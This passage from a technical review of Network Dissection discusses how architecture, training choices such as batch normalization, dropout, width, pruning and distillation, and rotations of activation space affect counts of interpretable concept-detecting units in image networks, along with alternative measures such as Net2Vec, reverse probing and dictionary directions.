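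Networks with more unique object detectors generally had higher accuracy. The main exception was ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had the highest accuracy on action40, although the version trained on Places matched more objects. Bau and colleagues suggested that accuracy depends on both the number of concepts and whether they suit the new task. The other tests fit this idea, since networks trained on Places did better on the scene collections and networks trained on ImageNet did better on caltech256.

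The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters in the charts, with the supervised networks higher on both measures. This gap would produce a positive correlation even if the number of detectors made no difference to accuracy within either cluster. Wide layers also give the classifier more activations, so width could raise both the number of detectors and the accuracy.

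There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that single-unit matches themselves help the classifier. A random rotation mixes the units, but a linear classifier can undo the mixing by rotating its weights in the same way. The standard penalty on large weights depends only on their overall length, which a rotation does not change. The classifier would therefore be equally accurate on the rotated layer, however many concepts the rotated units matched. A layer with more detectors may have a more useful set of features, but the features don't each need their own unit to be useful.

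### Other differences between the networks

The five networks differ in depth, width, how their layers connect, normalization, training recipe and the resolution of their last activation maps, and ranking the finished networks cannot separate the effects of these differences. For example, the two networks that use batch normalization rank first and second, but adding batch normalization to AlexNet lowered the count in Bau and colleagues' experiment.

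Resolution could especially affect the comparison of VGG and GoogLeNet. Each position in a last-layer map corresponds to about 0.5% of the image in VGG, where the maps are 14 by 14, and about 2% in GoogLeNet, where they are 7 by 7. The larger positions make it harder for a mask to follow the outline of a small object. To illustrate the method, Bau and colleagues showed each network's two best units for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes. Eight of GoogLeNet's ten came from an earlier module, inception_4e, which has 14 by 14 maps. Measuring GoogLeNet at its last layer may therefore put it at a disadvantage. However, ResNet-152 ranks first even though its maps are also 7 by 7.

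How a network is trained can considerably change the concepts its units match, even when the architecture stays the same. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard networks with versions trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to mislead them. They gave each unit the label with its highest IoU and counted units over several layers. In AlexNet, adversarial training more than doubled the number of colour units and reduced the number of object units by 28%. AlexNet also had 30 fewer dog units and 40 more sky units. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 also shifted towards colours and textures. These figures count units, not unique concepts, so they don't show how the headline score would change.

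*Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested a training penalty that makes the filters in a layer less similar to one another. A ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet with this penalty had more unique detectors at every layer tested than one trained without it. Two research groups could therefore report different levels of interpretability for the same architecture if they trained it differently.

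Newer architectures make it harder to measure every network in the same way. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied Network Dissection to a vision transformer, which has no convolutional activation maps, so the researchers had to build a map by assigning each value to the image patch it came from. They also ran CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to label units, with the same images and concepts. It gave more diverse labels than Network Dissection on two of the three architectures, but not on ConvNeXt-base, a recent convolutional network. The choice of labelling method could therefore change how architectures compare.

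Bau and colleagues examined repeated training runs of AlexNet on Places205, but only one run each of VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 per training set. So it is also unclear how much the counts for these four architectures would vary if someone trained them again from different random weights. This matters most where the counts are close, as with VGG-16 and GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet.

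## Changing one training choice at a time: batch normalization, dropout, width and pruning

To isolate the effect of each training choice, Bau and colleagues trained variants of a single network. Their baseline was an AlexNet trained on Places205 for 300,000 iterations of 256 images each. They published the counts only as bar charts, so the table gives only the direction of each change.

| Variant | What changed | Accuracy on Places205 | Effect on the concepts matched |
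|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | new random starting weights | about 50.0% | little change |
| No dropout | dropout removed from the fully connected layers | 49.2% | more textures, fewer objects |
| Batch normalization | added at every convolutional layer | 50.5% | marked fall |

The accuracies lie within 1.3 percentage points of each other, and the most accurate variant is the one whose count fell.

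### Random starts, training length and fine-tuning

The three repeats ended with similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors, so an unlucky initialization probably doesn't explain the large fall with batch normalization. The comparison doesn't show how much batch-normalized networks vary, because it includes only one.

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 iterations. By then the network had processed 2.56 million images, slightly more than one pass through Places205. Zhou and colleagues followed the network for 3 million iterations, ten times as many as the baseline. They found no sign that conv5 units go through a stage of detecting textures or materials before they detect objects or parts. Some units did change labels, however. One matched roads before it matched cars, and another matched roads before it matched airplanes, probably because cars and airplanes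 often appear on tarmac. Detectors emerge during training, so two networks can have different counts simply because one trained for longer.

Fine-tuning on a second dataset also changes which concepts units match. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, two dog units became units for horses and cows, which fits scene categories such as pasture and corral. Another unit matched "white" and "crystalline" before it matched waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed their concept, only 13 moved to a similar kind of object, and 8 moved to something with no clear resemblance to the old concept. The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, but sooner.

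### Dropout in different layers

When dropout was removed from the fully connected layers, fewer conv5 units matched objects and more matched textures. Accuracy also fell by 0.8 points, so the change could be due to the network being weaker overall rather than to the removal of dropout itself.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, added dropout to conv5 itself, switching off a random half of the layer's units for each training batch. The number of interpretable units in conv5 fell sharply, and accuracy fell by 2%. Dropout's effect on the count therefore seems to depend on the layer where it is applied, since dropout after conv5 seems to go with more object detectors in conv5, while dropout inside conv5 removes many of them.

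The fall makes sense because a network can't rely on a single unit to detect beds when dropout removes it half of the time. The network could keep several copies of the unit or spread the information about beds over many units. Copies would reduce the number of unique detectors more than the total number. The total also dropped, which suggests spreading, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues likewise concluded that dropout scatters information about each class across the layer.

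### Why batch normalization might lower the count

Bau and colleagues took the batch-normalization result as a warning against judging a network's representation by accuracy alone. Their intuition about the cause was that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. The effect would then resemble that of a random rotation, which removed 80% of conv5's unique detectors in a separate experiment.

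The difficulty is that batch normalization does not whiten. Whitening gives every unit a variance of 1 and also removes all correlations between units, so that the covariance matrix of the layer becomes the identity matrix I. For any rotation Q,

QᵀIQ = I

so whitened activations remain white after any rotation, and no set of axes is special. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, pointed out that batch normalization keeps the standardization but leaves out the decorrelation.

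Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.8. Batch normalization gives each a variance of 1 but leaves their correlation at 0.8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees then gives two new variables with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Batch normalization along these new axes would shrink the first variable and stretch the second, which it did not do along the original axes, so the choice of axes still matters in a batch-normalized layer. Chen, Bei and Rudin measured the correlations between units in the 16th layer of a ResNet-18 and found that they remained relatively strong after batch normalization.

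Rectification is a second obstacle to free rotation because it sets each unit's negative values to zero, and a rotation beforehand changes which values are negative.

A weaker version of the explanation could still be right. The convolution before each normalization step does mix units, and training may produce mixed units more readily when all units have a similar scale. Neither paper on Network Dissection tested this. One could test it by searching the batch-normalized AlexNet for combinations of units that match the missing concepts. If training only rotated the axes, some rotation should recover most of those concepts. If no rotation does, the network has probably learned different features.

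### How general the batch-normalization result is

ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use batch normalization and have the two highest counts in the architecture comparison, so batch normalization doesn't prevent a high count. Their counts don't refute the AlexNet result, because both networks are also much deeper and wider than AlexNet and might have matched even more concepts without batch normalization. The AlexNet experiment shows only that in one architecture, trained once on one dataset, adding batch normalization went with a drop in the count too large to be explained by random initialization.

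The closest thing to a replication comes partly from the same researchers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues again added batch normalization to the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places, and accuracy stayed about the same. They then disabled one unit at a time and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for any single scene category. These drops were smaller in the batch-normalized network than in the baseline, so individual units carried less information about particular classes, which is consistent with the 2017 result. However, they reported a new concept count only for dropout in conv5, not for batch normalization.

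Independent evidence comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They trained an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, four times with batch normalization and four times without. For each unit they calculated its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

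Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them. Many units had high selectivity when the network was trained without batch normalization. Adding batch normalization substantially lowered selectivity, although each unit carried more information about the classes overall. Batch normalization seems to favour units that carry information about several classes at once.

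However, a unit with low class selectivity can still detect a clear concept. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit that responded equally to the eyes of all six, and to nothing else, would be a perfect eye detector but have a selectivity of only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues said they had not measured selectivity for features and that it was unclear whether their results would carry over. Their experiment makes the AlexNet result more believable but does not confirm it.

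Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, later changed class selectivity directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes it. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Increasing it lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried. These results fit the pattern in AlexNet, where the count fell while accuracy rose slightly, and suggest that training for accuracy does not generally push units to respond to a single class.

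There is also some evidence against decorrelation as the cause. The training penalty in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* is meant to decorrelate the units of a layer, and it raised the number of units that matched concepts in a ResNet-34. The study calls every unit with an IoU of at least 0.04 a "unique detector", so its counts may include several units for the same concept.

### Concept whitening as a remedy

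Bau and colleagues ended their discussion by calling for ways to keep the benefits of batch normalization without losing interpretability. Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed a replacement for the batch-normalization layer that makes use of the freedom to rotate. Their module first whitens the activations z:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. It then applies a rotation Q, which the training process chooses so that images of a given concept have high average activations along the axis reserved for that concept. Training alternates between two tasks. The network learns to classify its usual images, and after every 20 batches the procedure adjusts Q using separate pictures of the concepts.

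The module has little effect on accuracy. Chen, Bei and Rudin inserted it into networks already trained on Places365 and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet-18, the largest change among four networks, and rose from 55.3% to 55.5% in DenseNet-161.

Concept whitening also made concepts easier to tell apart. In a standard ResNet-18, activations for images of two different concepts were on average 0.94 times as similar as those for images of the same concept. With concept whitening, the ratio was 0.35. As a control, Chen, Bei and Rudin trained a batch-normalized network to classify the same concepts along its first few axes. Its ratio was still 0.85, so concept labels alone were not enough to separate the concepts. The whitened axes also generally ranked images of their concept above other images more reliably than the best single unit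 of a standard network did.

None of these measures is the concept count, and it isn't obvious that the count would rise. The experiments aligned three to seven concepts at a time, all chosen in advance, and left the layer's other axes without an assigned concept. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, which is probably the closest a shallow layer can get to airplanes. Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledged that complete decorrelation may be too strict, because concepts such as airplane and sky do occur together.

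### Widening the last convolutional layer

To test width, Bau and colleagues enlarged conv5 from 256 units to 768 and trained the network on Places365. This network had many more detectors and unique detectors than the standard AlexNet, but its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts.

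The widened network also lacked the two hidden fully connected layers that can recombine conv5 units before classification in the standard AlexNet. Instead, it averaged each conv5 unit over the whole image and computed the class scores directly from the 768 averages. Conv5 therefore had to supply features that were useful without that recombination, which could produce more detectors even at the old width. A 256-unit network with the same averaging step would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

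The levelling-off beyond 768 units is less susceptible to this problem. Bau and colleagues suggested that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it recognize scenes. Broden could also contribute, since many of its concepts cover too few pixels for any unit to match.

In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of conv2, conv3 and conv4. The widened layers had more unique detectors, and accuracy was about half a point higher than in the standard AlexNet. Widening layers can therefore increase the number of unique detectors with a small gain or a small loss in accuracy.

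### Removing weights but keeping the units

Pruning can shrink a network without changing its width. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) removed individual weights from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but kept all of its units, so the pruned network could in principle match as many concepts as before. In each cycle, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. They did this for three networks with different random starts.

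They thought pruning might raise the number of concept detectors by removing superfluous structure, lower it by forcing the network to compress its concepts, or have no effect. The number did not change until only 16.8% of the weights remained, after eight rounds of pruning (0.8⁸ = 0.168). Below that level, the numbers of detectors and concepts gradually declined, and accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Scenes and objects were the most likely concepts to disappear.

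Some individual units again changed even though the total was stable. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that were detectors in the original network were still detectors, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Roughly 56% of the original detectors therefore kept their label (0.8 × 0.7).

Frankle and Bau used an IoU cut-off of 0.05 throughout, instead of 0.04, so their counts can be compared with each other but not with those from 2017. Their result suggests that the number of weights has little influence on the count as long as accuracy doesn't drop. It doesn't extend to pruning whole units, which would make the layer narrower, and they tested no other architecture.

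*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reset the remaining weights to their random starting values after each round of pruning. Using its own labelling method, it found that some units in the pruned network were interpretable before any retraining. Which weights are removed depends on earlier training, so the pattern of missing weights can carry some of what the network had learned. The number of texture units decreased as pruning continued.

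### Knowledge distillation and label smoothing

In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a trained "teacher" as well as from the correct labels. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, used the count to compare it with label smoothing, a technique that replaces part of the correct label with equal probabilities for all classes. In the simplest case the training target for both methods has the same form:

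target = (1 − α) · correct label + α · q

In label smoothing, q gives every class the same probability, whereas in distillation it is the teacher's output, which for a picture of a border collie gives more probability to other dogs than to valleys or seat belts. Comparing the two therefore nearly isolates the effect of information about which classes resemble each other.

For each method, the table gives averages over three ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and scored at the last convolutional layer. In self-distillation the teacher has the same architecture as the student. Factor transfer passes on a compressed version of the teacher's internal activations.

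| Training method | Accuracy | All detectors | Unique detectors | Object detectors | Scene detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 69.94% | 275 | 162 | 146 | 41 |
| Label smoothing | 70.13% | 219 | 153 | 107 | 45 |
| Distillation | 70.80% | 312 | 166 | 155 | 74 |
| Self-distillation | 70.63% | 316 | 169 | 173 | 46 |
| Factor transfer | 71.40% | 304 | 172 | 162 | 32 |

Han and colleagues concluded that distillation makes networks more interpretable and label smoothing makes them less so. The total number of detectors supports this, rising 13% with distillation and falling 20% with label smoothing. But the number of unique detectors, which was the original headline score, barely changes, rising by 4 with distillation and falling by 9 with label smoothing. The published figures are averages over three runs, with no measure of how much the runs differed.

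Han and colleagues define a unique detector as a unit that matches only one concept, whereas the original score counts the different concepts that units match. If their numbers follow the definition in the text, they are not the original headline score.

Han and colleagues' explanation also fits the totals only loosely. They argued that information about similar classes makes activation maps follow objects more closely. But ordinary distillation produced a net gain of 37 detectors, with 33 more for scenes, only 9 more for objects, and losses among parts and materials. They suggested that the maps had grown to include some of the background. Self-distillation fits their explanation better, since object detectors made up most of its gain.

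Distilled networks still had more detectors in total when Han and colleagues varied both thresholds and the architecture. They also distilled from a teacher trained with label smoothing and varied the temperature, a setting that flattens the teacher's output so that it conveys more about which classes are similar. As the temperature rose from 1 to 4, the number of detectors increased while accuracy fell, so better classification alone does not explain the higher totals.

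Other measures of interpretability give conflicting results for distillation. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020), which counts visual concepts differently, generally found that distilled networks had more concepts on the object and fewer in the background. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 and examined which pixels contributed most to the network's decisions. In all five configurations, the fine-grained pattern of these contributions scored worse than in a ResNet-34 trained without a teacher. A training method can therefore increase the number of detectors and still do worse on another reasonable test of interpretability.

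### Normalization in image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these images from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) scored the generator's units against the objects in its own images, using labels from a segmentation network. They compared three versions of one design. Giving the discriminator statistics on how much the images in a batch vary led units to match over 40% more types of object, part and material. Adding pixelwise normalization to that version raised the number of matching units by 19%.

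Pixelwise normalization bears on the explanation for AlexNet. At each position of the activation maps, it divides the values of all units by their root mean square. A rotation does not change the root mean square, so pixelwise normalization, unlike batch normalization, does not depend on the choice of axes. If this were enough to mix concepts across units, the number of matches should have fallen. However, generators and classifiers may behave differently, and the scoring also differed. A unit needed an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 75%, with a separate activation threshold for each concept.

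The images also became more realistic with each addition, so quality and the number of matching units rose together, unlike in the batch-normalized AlexNet. But Bau, Zhu and colleagues cautioned that their method was not designed to compare the quality of GANs.

More recently, researchers have used the count to judge methods of interpreting a network as well as methods of training it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) kept the original IoU cut-off of 0.04 but, instead of individual units, scored 512 learned directions in a ResNet-18, each of which can combine several units. Of these, 407 were detectors, matching 269 different concepts, including 165 scenes and 66 objects.

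## Rotating the representation: is the meaning in single units?

Scoring units one at a time makes sense only if single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had seen no such difference in 2013. Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for the matches they found. The first, which they treated as the default, is that most directions in a layer's activation space match concepts, so a unit does too. The second is that matches are unusual, and training aligns the units with the special directions that produce them. Under the first explanation, mixing the units at random should change which concepts they match but not how many. Under the second, the number should fall.

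### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues ran the test on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. At each position in an image, they replaced the layer's 256 activations a with Qa, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix:

QᵀQ = I

Multiplying the activations by the orthogonal matrix Q rotates the activation space without stretching it, so no information is lost. Network Dissection generated Q by filling a 256 by 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then making its columns perpendicular and of length 1, which makes every rotation equally likely. It then scored the 256 new variables on Broden as if they were units.

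The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. MIT CSAIL's list for the same architecture and training set has 64 concepts, so an 80% drop would leave about 13.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, using fractional powers of Q. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of turns in 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α turns each plane by the fraction α of its angle. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased from 0 to 1. For a random rotation, the angles are spread almost evenly between −180 and 180 degrees, so the average weight that an original unit keeps in its rotated version is

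sin(πα)/(πα)

This is 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5, 0.30 at α = 0.75 and 0 at α = 1. The count therefore fell as each new variable depended less on a single old unit.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The count dropped substantially in both networks, so the result does not depend on a single choice of Q. The drop was larger in the Places365 network, which started with more detectors.

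Rotation leaves the layer just as useful for classification. Let g stand for all the layers after conv5. A new network g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation and then continues as before, so it gives the same output for every image.

This construction requires knowing Q, which a network in training would not know. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether training can cope with rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet trained on Places365 up to the pooling layer after conv5 and retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the ordinary activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The small difference is unsurprising, because the first fully connected layer can undo the rotation as a linear classifier can, by using WQᵀ in place of the weights W (WQᵀQa = Wa).

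Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of a network's ability to classify nor a requirement for it. Two networks can have the same accuracy, and even the same outputs, but very different numbers of units that match labelled concepts.

### Why mixing lowers the count

Each rotated unit is a weighted sum of the 256 old ones:

r_j = Σ_k Q_jk a_k, with Σ_k Q_jk² = 1

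The 256 squared weights for each new unit add up to 1, so they average 1/256. A typical weight is therefore about 1/16 in size, and the largest is usually only about 3/16. This limits how much a strong response to beds in one old unit can affect any new unit. The new unit's highest values occur where old units with larger positive weights respond strongly, and those units respond to different things. Its mask still contains the top 0.5% of activations, but it now covers parts of many concepts.

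The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low enough to tolerate some sharing. Suppose that n concepts share a unit's mask equally, and that each concept covers the same total area as the mask. The unit's IoU with each of them is then

IoU = 1/(2n − 1)

This IoU is above the 0.04 threshold for up to 12 concepts, so mixing a few perfect detectors would not necessarily lower the count. Real detectors are much closer to the threshold. If a unit has an IoU of 0.10 and the areas are equal, 18% of its mask lies on the concept. Halving that share lowers the IoU to 0.048, which still passes, but cutting it to a third lowers the IoU to 0.031, which fails. In MIT CSAIL's list, 86 of the 102 detectors score below 0.10, so fairly mild mixing could remove most of them.

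The 2013 comparison may have come out differently because Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues judged only the top images. Zhou and colleagues showed the best detectors for five concepts before and after rotation. For most of the concepts, the single unit had both a higher IoU and more convincing images. For heads, the best rotated detector had a lower IoU, but its top images looked highly consistent. A mixture of units can respond most strongly to a handful of heads and still miss most of the heads in the dataset.

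### Better than random axes, but not necessarily the best

The fall of 80% is strong evidence that conv5's units are not just typical directions. It doesn't show that they are the best directions, because the rotations were random and a carefully chosen set of axes might match more concepts than the units do. It also doesn't show that concepts are confined to single units, since a layer can have a unit that detects dogs and still carry much of its information about dogs in other units. In the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), one of the method's inventors wrote that some individual neurons seem to encode specific concepts, but many others seem to lack a clear meaning.

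De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the axes of 12 language models with random rotations and with the best rotation. For each unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another model, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is small, but the models' own axes did better in every pair of models. A rotation optimized to improve the match did much better than either. The three ranked in the same order when units were matched to linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

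These correlations can't be compared directly with a drop in the number of detectors, because that number depends on a cut-off. The gap to the best rotation may also be smaller in image networks. De Varda and colleagues noted that earlier work found the axes of convolutional networks were much closer to the optimum. But that work measured how well axes agree across networks and brains, not how well they match labelled concepts.

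### Net2Vec: learned combinations of units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for the best combination of units for each Broden concept. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In their segmentation task, each unit is either on or off at a given position, depending on whether its activation exceeds the usual 0.5% threshold. Training finds a weight w_k for each unit, and the method marks a position as part of the concept if

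σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[a_k > T_k]) > 1/2

Here 1[…] is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A second task, classification, only requires deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. For this task, the method combines each unit's average activation. Fong and Vedaldi compared the combinations with the best single unit on images that were not used to choose the weights or the unit.

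| Share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (682 concepts) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classification (1,189 concepts) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A single unit is a special case of a combination, so with enough data a combination should never do worse than a single unit. Most of the exceptions seem to come from a lack of data or from very small objects. Of the 133 concepts for which classification at conv5 did not improve, 103 had at most 20 training images. The size of the gains is more informative than the percentages. In networks trained with labels, combinations did two to four times as well as single units. The gain could be fourfold even for a simple concept such as a colour.

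The combinations needed only part of the layer. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of conv5 units, segmentation was best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. This network therefore seems to represent an object with more than one unit, but only a small fraction of the 256.

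Concepts also share units. Unit 66 in conv5 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, but Network Dissection would give it only one label. The learned weights for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 would mean that both sets of weights had the same proportions across units.

The single-unit scores are still meaningful. For 82% of the concepts at conv5, units with a higher IoU tended to have a larger positive weight in the combination. The best single unit is usually part of the network's representation of a concept, but it misses much of that representation. The best units for dogs and trains had an IoU of zero on many images that contained them, often because none of the unit's activations exceeded the threshold.

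In Net2Vec's tests of five self-supervised AlexNets, combinations of units did five to six times as well as single units, a larger gain than in the networks trained with labels. Fong and Vedaldi took this as a sign that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more units. If so, that spreading partly explains why few of their single units matched a concept. But a low score is easier to multiply, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much of the gap with the label-trained networks would disappear if combinations were compared instead.

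In the other case, GoogLeNet's last layer did worse than VGG-16's even with combinations. Fong and Vedaldi attributed this to GoogLeNet's coarser maps. In the versions trained on ImageNet, GoogLeNet's earlier module inception_4e, which has finer maps, did better than VGG-16's last layer. This supports the suspicion that low resolution reduces GoogLeNet's count.

### A measure that does not depend on the axes

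Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, avoided the choice between units and combinations. Their method sorts images into 1,000 clusters according to the distances between their activation vectors. It then trains a linear model to predict an image's cluster from a list of the concepts in it. The score is the mutual information between clusters and concepts:

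I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts)

H(cluster) is the uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to, and H(cluster | concepts) is the uncertainty that remains once its concepts are known. The score is high if the network groups images in ways that the concepts explain.

A rotation Q leaves all distances unchanged, since ‖Qu − Qv‖ = ‖u − v‖ for any two activation vectors u and v. The clusters and the score therefore stay the same. An AlexNet that lost 80% of its unique detectors to a rotation would still have the same score on this measure.

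The measure can also capture a combined concept. If a network puts red apples in their own cluster, the score rises even when no direction in the layer separates red things in general from everything else. Network Dissection would probably record at most "apple" or "red" for such a network.

On a normalized scale from 0 to 100, a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels scored 83.2, well above every self-supervised ResNet-50. Training with labels also gave better results in the concept counts for AlexNet, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from how concepts line up with units. But Laina and colleagues included the 1,000 ImageNet classes in their list of concepts, which favours a network trained to recognize them.

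Self-supervised methods ranked somewhat differently by this score than by accuracy. OBoW scored 71.5 and DINO 68.7, although a linear classifier was more accurate with DINO's features (75.3% against 73.8%). A more interpretable representation can therefore be less accurate, even when the measure of interpretability ignores the axes. Because it ignores the axes, the score doesn't measure whether a person could find a concept by inspecting one unit.

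### Units and dictionary directions in human tests

Dictionary learning replaces the units of a layer with a new set of directions, chosen so that a few of them are enough to describe each activation vector. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find such directions easier to understand than the units. The study had 481 participants and used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

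For each of 80 units per network, Colin and colleagues collected the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly. They approximated the layer's activations A for these images as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

where D contains ten directions, Z contains the strength of each direction in each image, and no entry in either is negative. They then paired the unit with the direction that was most often the strongest in those images. The paired directions mattered at least as much to the networks' decisions as the units did.

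Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that did not. They had to decide which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In a first experiment on ResNet-50, accuracy was 83.5% for directions and 78.8% for units. Colin and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes succeed by recognizing the kind of object, without finding the pattern the images shared. They therefore repeated the test with contrasting images whose object categories were more closely matched.

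| Network | Units | Dictionary directions | Axis-alignment of the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 0.45 |

The choice of axes changes the comparison between the networks. The two are about equally interpretable when compared by their units, but ResNet-50 is ahead by a statistically significant 3.6 percentage points on dictionary directions.

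The last column of the table offers an explanation. For a direction d in a layer with p units, the axis-alignment score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂)/(√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if all the weight is on one unit and 0 if every unit has the same weight. In a layer of 512 units, a direction with equal weights on 166 units would score 0.45, and one with equal weights on 195 units would score 0.40. The directions are thus far from single units in both networks, but further in ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues interpreted this as more superposition in ResNet-50, which would make its units look worse than its representation really is.

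The evidence for that interpretation is indirect. The alignment score measures how spread out the learned directions are, and features can be spread out even when there are no more of them than units. Colin and colleagues also tested only two networks, and thought their control for object categories only partly worked. Still, the experiment shows that a ranking based on units can differ from one based on directions for the same networks and task.

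### Why training might favour the unit axes

If a rotated layer works just as well, it is not obvious why training should align concepts with units. The most likely reason is the activation function, since rectification acts on each unit separately. The rotation test does not remove this influence, because it rotates the activations only after training.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this explanation by designing activation functions that favour directions other than those of the units. In small networks trained to reproduce images, the activations clustered around the directions that the function favoured, and they tended to align with the units only when the function favoured those. The other training choices, such as the starting weights and the optimizer, did not favour any particular axes, so the activation function is the likely cause. *Emergence of Quantised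 Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) also concluded that alignment with units results from design choices and is not fundamental to deep learning. These experiments used much smaller networks than ResNet-152, and other components could matter more in large ones.

The activation function can also change what a unit-level measure finds, even when the underlying organization is similar. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. They then looked for one part of the network needed for only one task and another part needed only for a different task. Their index is higher when removing each part harms its own task more selectively.

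| Activation function | Parts made of single units | Parts found after a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, a smooth form of rectification | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Tanh, which limits values to between −1 and 1 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The tanh network has separate parts for the two tasks, but they are visible only after a suitable rotation, not in the individual units, and the separation is less clear than in the softplus network. These parts serve whole tasks rather than visual concepts, but counting units that match concepts could miss structure in the same way.

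Activation functions are probably not the only cause. De Varda and colleagues found special axes in the residual stream of language models, where no activation function acts on each unit separately. The advantage of the models' own axes over random ones was close to zero before training (0.003 on average) and rose to 0.014 by the end. They suggested that the optimizer Adam might contribute, because it scales the update of each weight separately. If so, two networks with the same architecture could have different concept counts because they were trained with different optimizers.

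### What a low count can mean

A network may have few unique detectors because it doesn't represent many of Broden's concepts, or because it represents them in combinations of units. Such combinations can arise from superposition, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic distinguish from composition, in which a network represents something through several simpler features. For example, a layer with separate units for "red" and "round" could represent a red ball without superposition or a unit for red balls.

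Rotation affects the available measures differently, so using several together can help distinguish missing concepts from concepts spread across multiple units.

| Measure | Does rotating the layer change it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | yes | it scores each unit separately |
| Net2Vec, segmentation | yes | it applies a threshold to each unit before combining them |
| Net2Vec, classification with all units | no, for the best possible weights | the weights can absorb the rotation |
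| Reverse probing | no | distances stay the same |

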